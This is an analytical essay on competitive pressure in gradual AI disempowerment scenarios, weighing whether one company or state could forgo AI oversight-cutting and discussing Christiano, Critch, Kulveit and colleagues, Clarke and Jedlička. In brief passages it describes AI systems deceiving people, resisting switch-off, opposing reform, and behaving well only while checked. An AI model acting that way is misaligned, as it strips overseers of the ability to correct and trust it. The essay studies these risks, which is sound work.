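# Could any single company or state have held back? Competition and choice in stories of gradual AI failure

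## The claim, and four ways in which an actor "could not" hold back

In gradual AI failure, humans lose control over the future in small steps, without a machine revolt. Writers on AI risk usually contrast it with a takeover, in which one powerful system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the gradual accounts, most people go on doing their jobs while companies and governments give AI systems more of the work, then more of the decisions, largely because their rivals are doing the same.

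Three accounts matter most here. The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tells the proxy story: AI becomes very good at pursuing what people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and the measures drift away from what people wanted. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of the production web, in which management software spreads through industry, the automated companies trade more and more with each other, and humans find too late that they cannot stop them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, is more of an argument than a story. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve people mainly because they need people to run, so human influence drains away once AI takes over that role.

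All three claim that anyone who resists will lose out to those who do not. Christiano expects that some states may slow down and will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". In Critch's story, companies that automate less fall behind, and in one version so do countries with stricter rules. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". In what follows, "holding back" means that one actor slows, limits or forgoes an AI system while its rivals do not. The "competitive penalty" is what it loses to them by doing so.

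The penalty for holding back differs between developers and adopters. A developer builds the most capable AI models, and if it holds back, it risks losing customers, investors and researchers to the next developer. An adopter uses AI in place of human work or judgement, and if it holds back, it makes decisions more slowly or has higher costs than its competitors. There are few leading developers and many adopters, which affects how much difference one of them can make. States can be adopters, in their armies and administration, and they also write the rules for everyone else.

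### Four meanings

Does the claim imply that nobody had a choice? That depends on what "could not have held back" means, and it can mean at least four things:

1. The option was closed. It did not exist, or the people in charge did not see it.
2. Holding back was ruinous. The actor could have done it, but would have gone under, and its restraint with it.
3. Holding back was futile. The actor would have survived, but rivals would have supplied whatever it withheld.
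4. The outcome was out of reach for one. No single actor could change it, though several acting together could.

Suppose a company has an automated chief executive, and a panel of people reviews the executive's larger decisions once a week and may reverse them. The company's rivals have no such panel and close deals in hours, while this company takes days. The managers ask the board to end the review, the board agrees, and its members later say they could not have done otherwise.

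Holding back might really have been impossible. Perhaps the last people able to follow the decisions had already left, or perhaps the board read only reports that the automated executive wrote, and nothing in them suggested that a review was worth having. Christiano's story involves much of this blindness, since there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. By the end of Critch's story, the production web's facilities are too well defended, and too essential to basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. But both conditions belong to the later stages. Early in Critch's story, a board can refuse the management software by not buying it.

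In the ruinous and futile cases, the board can keep the review. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Bill Wringe draws on Holly Lawford-Smith's work to set out a useful test of ability, under which someone can do a thing if they can try to do it and are reasonably likely to succeed. A person locked in the bathroom cannot come to a demonstration, even though no law of physics forbids it, but they have no excuse if the door is so flimsy that a push would open it. The board passes the test easily, because it only has to vote no. It may be unable to keep the review *and stay in business*, or to keep the review *and thereby keep the economy in human hands*, but neither inability makes it unable to keep the review, so it still had a choice.

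The distinction matters because what an actor loses by holding back can change. A law can impose the same delay on every competitor, or a customer can pay extra for a company that people supervise. Neither would help a board that had no option to hold back.

Ruin can also change the economy when every board is free to choose. Suppose that half of all boards freely keep their reviews and the market then drives those companies out. The survivors are the ones that dropped the review, and the economy has moved just as it would have if nobody had been free. So the sentence about displacement could be true even in that world, depending on the size of the penalty and how long a company can bear it. A company can be at a disadvantage without being close to bankruptcy, and Kulveit and colleagues are more careful about this in the body of their paper than in its summary. They expect companies with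 strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

Ruin and futility are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. A leading developer might bankrupt itself by pausing and still delay the whole field by a year, which would be ruinous but not futile. A very rich company might keep its human panel forever and change nothing outside the company. Showing that restraint is ruinous requires knowing what happens to the actor, while showing that it is futile requires knowing what its rivals do next.

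### "If I don't, someone else will"

The futility argument has its own literature. Jonathan Glover criticized it in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that somebody else would otherwise take the job.

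Glover first rejects a related argument, that one's own contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit now does any villager a noticeable harm, but the villagers still lose their whole lunch. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each act counts for its fraction of the total, even when nobody could perceive that fraction. Voting is different because a sharp threshold separates winning from losing, so a vote that does not tip the result has no effect on who wins.

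If human control weakens a little with every company that stops checking its machines, the board's decision is like taking a bean from each plate. If little happens until some critical share of the economy runs itself, the decision matters only near that point. *What failure looks like* describes both cases, with a gradual loss of influence in the first half and, in the second, a point after which society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. So "one company is too small to matter" is a bad argument if the loss is gradual, but may be a good one if there is a threshold.

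Real replacement is harder to answer, because the act seems to make no difference. Glover thinks the usual retort, "what if everyone said that?", does not work. He draws on David Lyons, who argued that a proper description of the act must include the fact that an equally qualified person stands ready to do it. If everyone took the job *in those circumstances*, the outcome would still be the same. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the question can lead to terrible decisions. A state in a balance of threats might conclude that it should disarm because all states should, and then be destroyed because no other state did.

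Glover thinks it more promising to look at side effects. The scientist who refuses can do more useful work instead. A refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. He doesn't claim that side effects always settle the matter. They might be very small if the scientist is obscure and has a large family and no other prospects, but a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal.

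Applied to AI, the replaceability argument therefore depends on several factual claims, any of which could be wrong. When a developer withholds a model, the argument holds in full only if a rival has an equally capable one, releases it just as soon and takes no more care over it. Any gap in capability, timing or care is a difference that the restraint made. A leading developer, whose decisions the whole industry watches, is also more like Russell than the obscure scientist. The company with the review panel is more like the obscure scientist, since its customers can go elsewhere and its competitors can probably absorb its market share without trouble. Still, if it stays profitable, other boards can cite it when their managers say that human review is unaffordable, and each board that gives up its panel makes the remaining panels look more eccentric.

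### What several can do together

Now suppose that ten companies dominate the industry, that all ten boards would rather have human review everywhere than nowhere, and that each drops its review panel because the others are dropping theirs. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off as a result. No single board could have changed the outcome, but the ten together might have been able to.

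Derek Parfit spent some years on the relation between those two statements. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described the second mistake as thinking that when effects make an act right or wrong, "the only relevant effects are the effects of this particular act", as Petersson (2004) words it in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*. He partly retracted this in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), where he decided that the mistake had been his own and that judging a single person's act never requires appealing to what the group does. The retraction did not extend to the point about ability. Two people who fail to reach the best outcome may each have done the best they could given what the other did, yet they had "an alternative that neither, by himself, had", as Parfit puts it, crediting Frank Jackson.

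The same draft distinguishes such failures by comparing outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. A group that has stopped short of the summit is on a slope if any member could climb a little by moving alone, in a flat valley if a lone move changes nothing, and on a lower peak if a lone move makes things worse. In a flat valley, a member may as well try for the summit, since trying does no harm and others may follow. On a lower peak, each member needs some reason to expect that the rest will move too. Parfit adds that many apparent flat valleys are really lower peaks, because the lone attempt has some small downside.

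The competitive penalty alone does not put the ten boards on a lower peak, since a careful company's rivals gain most of what it loses. But if customers and capital move from the one careful company to nine careless ones, human control is weaker than before, and acting alone has made things worse. Parfit's people can miss the best outcome even though they all want it, and companies have the added aim of beating each other.

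Saying that the ten could together have kept their reviews credits them with a joint ability. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, starts with the example of a table that two people can carry across a room together but one of them cannot carry alone. She distinguishes this from an ability that people merely have in common, as when each of two people can crochet, and from an ability that belongs to a single agent, such as a corporation's power to improve its working conditions. Success also doesn't prove ability, since fifty conference delegates who each hit the bull's eye by luck were not able to do it. Similarly, if ten boards happened to keep their panels for ten unrelated reasons, that would show little about whether they could do so on purpose.

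Felix Pinkert has proposed further conditions for a group to be able to act together, which Wringe sets out in order to dispute them. A group can do something at once if exactly one pattern of action stands out as the way to do it and every member believes that her own part in that pattern is needed. It can do something indirectly if a first step, available now, would put it in that position later, and the relevant members know this. By these conditions, the ten boards probably cannot act together today, because "keep human review" might mean a weekly panel or a signature on the largest contracts, and no board knows which version the others have in mind. But they could meet and write a standard, and each would then know its part.

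Wringe thinks the requirement of belief is too strict. His hardest case is the German army in 1940. Lawford-Smith holds that the soldiers could not have launched a coup, because they had good reason to distrust one another and no means of coordinating. Wringe replies that if each had tried in the right way, they would have stopped Hitler, and that in this sense they could have. Albertzart objects to the idea that an ability can belong to a plurality, because a plurality has no will with which to exercise it. She instead treats joint ability as a relation between the agents.

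The stricter sense of "can" seems more useful here. In Wringe's sense, the ten companies, or all the world's developers, could almost always have held back together, so we learn little from this. We can find out whether they had a recognisable plan, knew their parts in it and had grounds to trust each other, and the answer may change from year to year. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that profit on shaping policy and opinion, which would make a common plan harder to reach. But Critch remarks that when a group of friends is walking to a restaurant, persuading all of them to go somewhere else is sometimes easier than persuading one to leave the group. Similarly, a board that would never drop behind its rivals might readily accept a rule that also bound those rivals.

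### What evidence could decide it

The stories can show only what they claim and how confidently. Game models are useful for finding the conditions under which the claim would hold, such as how large the penalty must be or how many rivals there must be before holding back alone stops making sense, but not for finding out whether those conditions hold in reality. Laboratory experiments test whether real people facing a shared loss manage to act together, though the stakes are small and the participants are usually strangers. The most direct evidence is the record of companies and states that did hold back, because it shows what penalties they faced and whether rivals filled the gap. But that record is biased, because a company that ruined itself by holding back may have left little trace. Almost every case also involves technology much weaker than the AI in the stories.

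## What the three stories say about the price of holding back

Christiano devotes half a sentence to what an actor would lose by holding back. Critch devotes a line or two to it in each of the three slower versions of his story, and Kulveit and colleagues devote one paragraph to companies and another to states. The passages differ on who holds back and what they lose, and none of them estimates how large the loss would be.

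### Christiano: mostly a story about measurement

In the proxy story, trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that society pursues whatever is easy to measure. In his story, the pursuit of profit eventually turns mostly into manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors who want to do some good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who falsely convince them that they are succeeding.

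In this story, only "some states" suffer for holding back, and no company does. Those states lose economic and military standing, presumably to the states that carried on. Christiano doesn't argue for this or explain why it would happen "rapidly". He adds that appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals. If AI systems have learned to inflate the signs of prosperity, a state that slowed down might be better off than the comparison suggests. Military weakness is harder to dismiss, since a rival could exploit it.

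Machine reasoning also outcompetes human reasoning in the story, but that could happen inside a single country with no rivals. Christiano remarks that if AI progressed fast enough, essentially the same problems would occur within one AI lab instead of across the world. Rivalry between states or companies would play little part in that version.

He also grants that restraint works for a while. People recognise bad proxies, improve them and restrict the worst abuses, and he mentions no competitive penalty for doing so. This ends because the system becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning. They then have to repair it by trial and error, which requires another measurable target and brings back the original problem. Eventually the AI systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, together work against any large reform. The public may push for change, but its demands are badly aimed,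 and because people really are getting richer, educated people are unsure that anything is wrong.

Cost comes up again in the second half of the story, where many automated systems might fail together. Christiano thinks that making society less dependent on these systems could be very expensive, and that people may not respond until they have had a clear warning. But the expense would deter even an actor with no competitors.

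### Critch: the same ending by several routes

Critch tells his story several times with different details, to show how little the details matter. In version 1a of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, managers discover that software can manage their staff. Companies that automate most of their decisions handle more deals, close them faster and negotiate more inventively, and other companies begin to fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with each other and with robotic manufacturers, until the group needs nothing from any other company. Nearly all their human workers leave on generous retirement packages. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Eventually the companies use up or destroy the farmland, drinking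 water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

In Version 1b, automation starts with engineers instead of managers, and companies that do not automate their software development fall behind. Other companies use their coding software to build negotiating software. Management is automated later, and the story ends the same way.

In version 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, with more exports and more goods for their citizens. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or "fall behind in significance". Critch does not explain that phrase. It could mean anything from a loss of prestige to a loss of sovereignty, so a country that fell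 behind might still be rich and in control of its own companies. Later, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch calls what these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the path, and the people in front may change along the way. In the production web, the pressure to produce more eliminates slower methods, including human ones, so the result is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first.

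On Critch's view, shutting down or fixing one company will not help much, because another will take over its part. This is a general form of the futility argument, but Critch does not conclude that the process is unstoppable. His remark that the whole group can be easier to turn than one member applies particularly when the group's agreement was already fragile, since a new suggestion may then be enough to change the plan. For the economy, he proposes reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways of doing business. He admits that what "tolerable" means in any particular industry still needs to be worked out.

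The restaurant example illustrates robustness well but punishment poorly. The straggler comes back because they want to eat with their friends, and nobody would have taken anything from them if they had stayed away, whereas a company that refuses to automate loses business to its rivals. This difference also affects how easily the whole group can change course. Friends who have agreed on a new restaurant have no reason to sneak off to the old one, but a company might profit a great deal by automating once its competitors have all promised not to.

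Critch mostly assumes that companies which automate less would fall behind. A reviewer on the forum where the post appeared objected that it overestimates how efficient markets are, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. In the comments, Christiano and Critch debated whether the market would drive out a company that keeps humans in charge. Critch himself cites research suggesting that competition works differently across industries and has sometimes raised standards.

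He also wrote a much faster version, 1d, in which nobody falls behind for holding back. Autonomous software organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. They build free houses and give many homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from calling for regulation. Governments respond slowly because everything seems to be going well. The process ends as badly as before, but here generosity wins much of the acceptance that fear of falling behind produces in the slower versions.

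### Kulveit and colleagues: pressure on companies, states and people

Competitive pressure is one of four reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for why companies would hand work and authority to AI. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resources, so a company that keeps strict human oversight would fall behind one that gives up more control. They cite books on AI and business for AI's advantages in decision-making, but they do not estimate how far behind the careful company would fall or how long it could survive.

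The other three would matter even to a company with weak competitors. AI workers can be copied for the price of computing power and never need rest, which attracts investors. Human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. And when people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Because governments set taxes and regulations, they control part of the price of holding back. If they taxed AI more and human labour less, a company that kept its staff would lose less to its rivals, even if the technology stayed the same.

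The paper's claim about states is more tentative. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation "might" be at a significant disadvantage against states more willing to give power to AI, especially if those states move early. Again, there are other incentives that would remain even without a rival. AI could make administration cheaper, and if a government can control its AI systems, they will not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle.

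Individuals face a penalty too. If much of culture and social life passes through AI systems, people who avoid them will miss out on both. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

They accept that people can make uncompetitive choices for a time. They cite a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe and summarise it as arguing that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even when everyone is locally free to depart from it temporarily. The boards that freely keep their human reviews and then go out of business are a similar case.

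Couldn't the state restrain companies, or public opinion restrain the state? The paper has three replies:

- Influence between the economy, culture and the state can serve any purpose. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.
- Using one system to rescue another can weaken the rescuer. If a state taxes AI profits and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on the state, but the state no longer depends on taxes from their work.
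- Companies, states and individuals each have their own reasons to adopt AI, so no part of society reliably stays out of it.

Suppose the voters of one country want human review in every large company. The companies that oppose the rule can spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising. The government needs the tax revenue from those profits, and the voters may get much of their news from AI systems. These pressures make a collective response harder over time, but they do not show that it must fail. Voters who still have power over the state can also use it to restrain companies. The paper answers "not necessarily" to the question of whether people would notice and coordinate, but it concludes that intervention is still possible.

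Its proposals fall into four groups:

- Measuring the loss of influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex legislation has become.
- Limiting AI's influence, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenues progressively and encouraging norms against overly autonomous systems.
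- Strengthening human influence, through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and better forecasting.
- Researching how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems working for people, which the paper calls "ecosystem alignment".

The competitive penalty matters most for the limits. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get around it. If only some countries adopt limits, the states where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, and think the success of these limits depends on international coordination. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

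### Why people might be unable to turn back

A competitive penalty can explain why people keep going in a bad direction, but not why they could never turn back. Sam Clarke noticed this gap in the proxy story, which does not have AI directly killing everyone and so is a permanent catastrophe only if people get stuck in it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, described five ways in which that could happen:

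1. Short-term incentives and collective action. Companies and governments that decline to use AI miss their short-term targets and lose influence to those that use it.
2. Regulatory capture. People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
3. Genuine ambiguity. Most of the available numbers look good, so people who think something is wrong have little more than a vague sense to go on.
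4. Dependency and deskilling. Society can no longer run without AI, and the schools that trained human doctors, lawyers and managers have closed.
5. Opposition. AI systems deceive people about how things are going, or resist attempts to switch them off because doing so would lower their scores.

Only the first is a collective action problem. Regulatory capture is a conflict between the people who profit from AI and everyone else. Ambiguity makes collective action harder, as Clarke points out, but a single world government could be just as unsure whether things were going well. Dependency could trap people even if they agreed completely. Clarke compares it to our dependence on electricity, which would badly destabilise society to give up even if research showed that using it would make the distant future worse. Opposition comes from the AI systems, so an agreement among humans would not remove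 it.

Clarke's modern example of a collective action problem is also doubtful. A police chief stops using a biased crime-prediction algorithm, reported crime goes up, and the chief's career suffers. But no rival police department necessarily gains from this, and a city could fix it by judging its police chiefs differently. The agricultural revolution is a better example. Farming communities outgrew and displaced their hunter-gatherer neighbours, even though farming may have made the average life less healthy (researchers dispute some of the evidence). Clarke sees a similar pattern in how the Māori acquired muskets. He regards his precedents as far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where these mechanisms did not operate.

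In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote that dependency and opposition captured his own reasons for expecting people to get stuck, and that the other three mechanisms were relevant but less important. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, put more weight on competition. She expected anyone seeking economic, political or military gain to have strong reasons to deploy powerful, general AI systems, which would at first benefit whoever deployed them but later destroy everything of value. Both could be right if competition leads people to deploy AI and dependency keeps them from withdrawing it. In that case, ending the competition would help much more before society depended on AI than afterwards.

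### Would people put up with it?

In all three accounts, resistance is weak or comes too late. Jedlička (2026) considers this implausible in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He mainly criticizes the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict.

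People respond to what they think a technology means for them, and Jedlička expects them to organise. He gives the examples of the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, writers in the United States have gone on strike for rules on AI. He notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones were. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ so much. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they *expect* transformative AI, and that could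 prevent it from arriving.

Kulveit and colleagues include some feedback that counteracts the trend, so the charge that they include only reinforcing feedback goes too far. They discuss boycotts, strikes, protests and revolution, and describe the threat of unrest as a check on state power. They also mention the "antibodies" that cultures develop against things like spam and online radicalisation, though they expect these to develop slowly. They explicitly consider what would happen if some countries gave up AI's economic benefits, although Jedlička reads them as assuming that AI spreads fairly uniformly. On revolt, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could let a state predict and suppress it. Jedlička acknowledges this argument but considers it peripheral to their account.

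He has a stronger point about the years before that. A state can rely on machines to put down a revolt only after it has automated much of its army and police. Until then, soldiers can refuse orders and workers can stop work, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about how people might use that power. Version 1c of the production web has a similar gap. Its governments leave the companies alone because a shutdown would mean civil war, but people who believed their survival was at stake might well choose to fight.

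Resistance would not remove the competitive penalty, though. If a labour movement wins strict limits on AI in one country, that country's companies and armed forces face whatever penalty comes with holding back. Resistance would change the outcome only if it succeeded in several leading countries at about the same time, or if the penalty were small enough for one country to bear. Jedlička doesn't estimate the penalty. He describes the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters as often short-lived, and he accepts that today's protests are too small to halt AI. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. So his argument gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but much less reason to expect that people would stop it.

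### How much each story needs the claim

Christiano's story depends least on the competitive penalty for holding back. Without the line about states that slow down, people would still pursue bad proxies and lose their ability to correct them. But a state that stopped in time might remain a place where people could think clearly about the future, and other countries could learn from it. The penalty rules out that escape, so it matters mainly for whether the failure is worldwide.

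The production web depends much more on competition, at least in its slower versions, because competitive pressure makes the process robust. If boards could decline the software without losing much, many might do so, and changing a few companies would matter. Even so, Critch's ending requires only that restraint by one company be futile, not that every careful company go bankrupt. The automated companies can supply each other, so a human-run company could survive next to them while they used up the water and farmland.

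The two parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depend on competition to different degrees. The first, that institutions neglect people they no longer need, does not require competition at all. The paper's example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to answer to its citizens. A government with no rivals could become less answerable in the same way if AI supplied its revenue. The second part, the competitive penalty for holding back, helps explain why people would fail to stop this neglect. If a country could keep humans in charge without falling far behind, its citizens could protect their influence without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.

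## Whether a company that keeps humans in charge would be driven out

Christiano doubted that the companies in the production web would stop serving their owners. In the 2021 discussion under Critch's post, he asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI was aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it reliably tried to do what they wanted. An aligned company could automate everything, join the same network of trades and reinvest as much as the others. The only difference would be that its shareholders could withdraw the proceeds and spend them on whatever people need.

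It therefore matters whether "keeping humans in charge" means oversight or ownership. Under human oversight, people approve or reverse the company's decisions, as the weekly review panel does. Under human ownership, they may approve almost nothing, but they receive the profits and can take back control when they ask for it. Christiano's company can give up most human oversight and still be owned by humans. Competition puts companies that decide slowly at a disadvantage, but he saw no reason why human ownership should disadvantage a company that decides quickly.

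He also thought that if the companies were heading for a disaster that would kill their owners, an automated chief executive that served those owners should explain this to the board. And he asked why machines that could still build factories and supply electricity while food and oxygen ran short wouldn't put the same effort into keeping the shareholders alive.

### The board that stops asking

Critch replied that by this stage the board has told the chief executive to stop consulting it. At first they meet regularly, and the board's corrections keep the company close to what the board members want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, which Critch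 blames partly on antitrust law.

Christiano considered this a description of badly aligned AI. Alignment research is supposed to prevent systems that keep the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants, or that behave well only while someone can check. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against ignoring small shortfalls. For example, 0.9999 is almost 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. That calculation fits a company whose errors build up uncorrected, but errors have much less time to build up if the owners can still inspect the company once a year and change its instructions.

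Another participant suggested that the two men were imagining different check-ins. If a few people can do a check-in in a couple of days, the AI is probably already close to what the board wants, and only competition explains why the board gives up the check-ins. If each check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly aligned from the start. An agreement among boards could preserve the quick check-ins, but a company that needs laborious ones also needs better-aligned AI.

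### What looking after people costs in the long run

Christiano and Critch agree that this disadvantage is tiny. Christiano relied on an argument by Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. Shulman imagined two civilisations settling the universe: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait to pursue happiness until there is nowhere left to go. Until then, they only need to carry instructions about what to do later. Shulman suggested that carrying them might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion, so they would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years while the Locusts travelled ten billion.

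Because our universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years can be reached, so the race ends long before that difference matters. In an infinite universe, it would eventually decide the race. The Eudaimonians also have to keep their original goals. Shulman thinks they could, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors far more reliably than living things copy genes.

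A company's owners can similarly postpone their dividends, but oversight is harder to postpone because a review years after a decision may be too late to change anything.

Christiano also gave a more everyday example, in which the world saves 99% of its income and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the share falls by only about 31%, which strengthens his point. He added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

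Critch accepted all this for the long run but not for the early years, when several countries or companies are acquiring powerful AI at once. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group that puts efficiency first emerges within A. The change is too subtle to alarm anyone, but it makes A more productive. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders have little power over the group, and B lets a similar group grow to keep up.

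Christiano kept asking what made the efficient group better at competing. Spending less on people would hardly be enough, since B could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living with a small fraction of its wealth. Critch answered that B would often find it easiest to copy the group or invest in it. Christiano pointed out that this assumes the group already has an advantage, and his argument is the stronger one here. The clearest advantage in Critch's account is the speed a company gains by dropping its check-ins, so his case depends heavily on how much oversight slows a company down and for how long.

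### Could the careful company copy its rivals?

Christiano had already written about a more general version of this question in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain similar influence. If it holds, a careful company can do whatever works for its rivals and keep the profits for its owners. Christiano offered it as a premise for other arguments and described several ways it could fail.

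The researcher Wei Dai questioned this in the comments. Dai argued that some strategies are too subtle for people to understand, and that an AI that defers to its owners would repeat their mistakes, while a rival's AI could exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind, such as earning money for the owner while leaving the owner in control of the business and its earnings. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to assume narrow instructions when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were steps in training, and that the AI people actually used would know as much as unaligned AI about which resources were worth having.

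Dai's objection also applies to our board. A board that approves each large contract doesn't need to trust its AI chief executive very much, but it slows the company down. The company is faster if the board only tells the AI to make money and hand over control on request, but then the board's ownership is worth nothing unless the AI will hand over control. So the board can keep ownership without oversight only if the AI is trustworthy, which may be hard to find out without oversight.

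Christiano also worried that some owners might not try to copy their rivals' strategy safely. They might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, even if someone else has worked out how to build an aligned one.

### Selection without anybody choosing it

In 1950, long before this debate, the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can favour profitable practices even if no manager understands why they are profitable. Companies that make losses disappear, those that make profits survive, and others imitate the survivors. Critch's story depends on much the same process, since the automated companies can take over the economy without any board wanting them to.

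In Alchian's account, a company has to make a profit to survive, but not the *largest possible* profit. Suppose a rival sells for $100 something that costs it $80 to make. If human oversight adds 10% to costs, a company that keeps humans in charge spends $88 and still earns $12 per sale, so it can keep going if its owners accept a lower return. But if competition has pushed the rival's margin down to $5, the same oversight raises costs from $95 to $104.50, and the company loses $4.50 on every sale. It then needs customers who will pay more or owners who will cover its losses.

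### Costs that compound and costs that do not

A company can also survive and still be left behind. How far behind depends on whether holding back costs it a level or a rate. A level cost makes the company smaller by a fixed proportion, after which it grows as fast as its rivals. A rate cost makes it grow more slowly every year. If the company loses *c* of growth a year (0.02 for two percentage points), then after *t* years its size relative to a rival that started out equal is

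*e*^(−*ct*)

The table gives the careful company's size as a percentage of its rival's. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real cost of oversight.

| Cost of holding back | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Never |
| 2 points of growth a year | 90% | 67% | 37% | After about 35 years |
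| 20 points of growth a year | 37% | 2% | Less than 0.01% | After about 3.5 years |

For the first five years, it would be hard to tell the one-off loss from the two-point penalty by looking at the companies' sizes. A board that measured only the current gap could easily mistake a growing disadvantage for a constant one.

A company can also be outgrown without shrinking. If two companies start at the same size, and the rival grows at 5% a year and the careful one at 3%, then after 35 years the careful company is about half the rival's size but almost three times its original size. This is harmless if the owners only want a good income, but less so if both companies need the same land, electricity or computer chips, because the larger one can outbid the smaller.

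### What turns a level into a rate

Setting up a review panel is a level cost, and so is always being one week behind a rival that grows at an ordinary speed. But a recurring expense can become a rate cost if the company pays for its growth out of profits. In the example where oversight cuts the profit on each sale from $20 to $12, a company that reinvests all its profits has 40% less to reinvest, and it grows 40% more slowly if growth is proportional to reinvestment. Outside investors could fill the gap if they were willing to accept the lower return.

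Delay has a similar effect if each round of growth has to wait for the last. Suppose a company develops a product in four weeks, uses what it has learned to develop the next one, and so on. A one-week review makes each round last five weeks, so the company grows at four-fifths the speed of a rival that skips the review. If the two start at the same size, the company falls to half the rival's size once the rival has grown 32-fold, which could take a very long time. Now suppose AI cuts development to one day, while people still need a week for the review. Each round takes the company eight days and the rival one, so the company falls to half the rival's size when the rival has only slightly more than doubled.

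This explains how Critch's worry about the early years could come true. People do not review decisions faster when machines make decisions faster, so the same review panel puts the company at a greater disadvantage as AI improves. The company can reduce the disadvantage by reviewing only a sample of decisions, or by checking decisions after they take effect and reversing the bad ones, though some decisions cannot be reversed.

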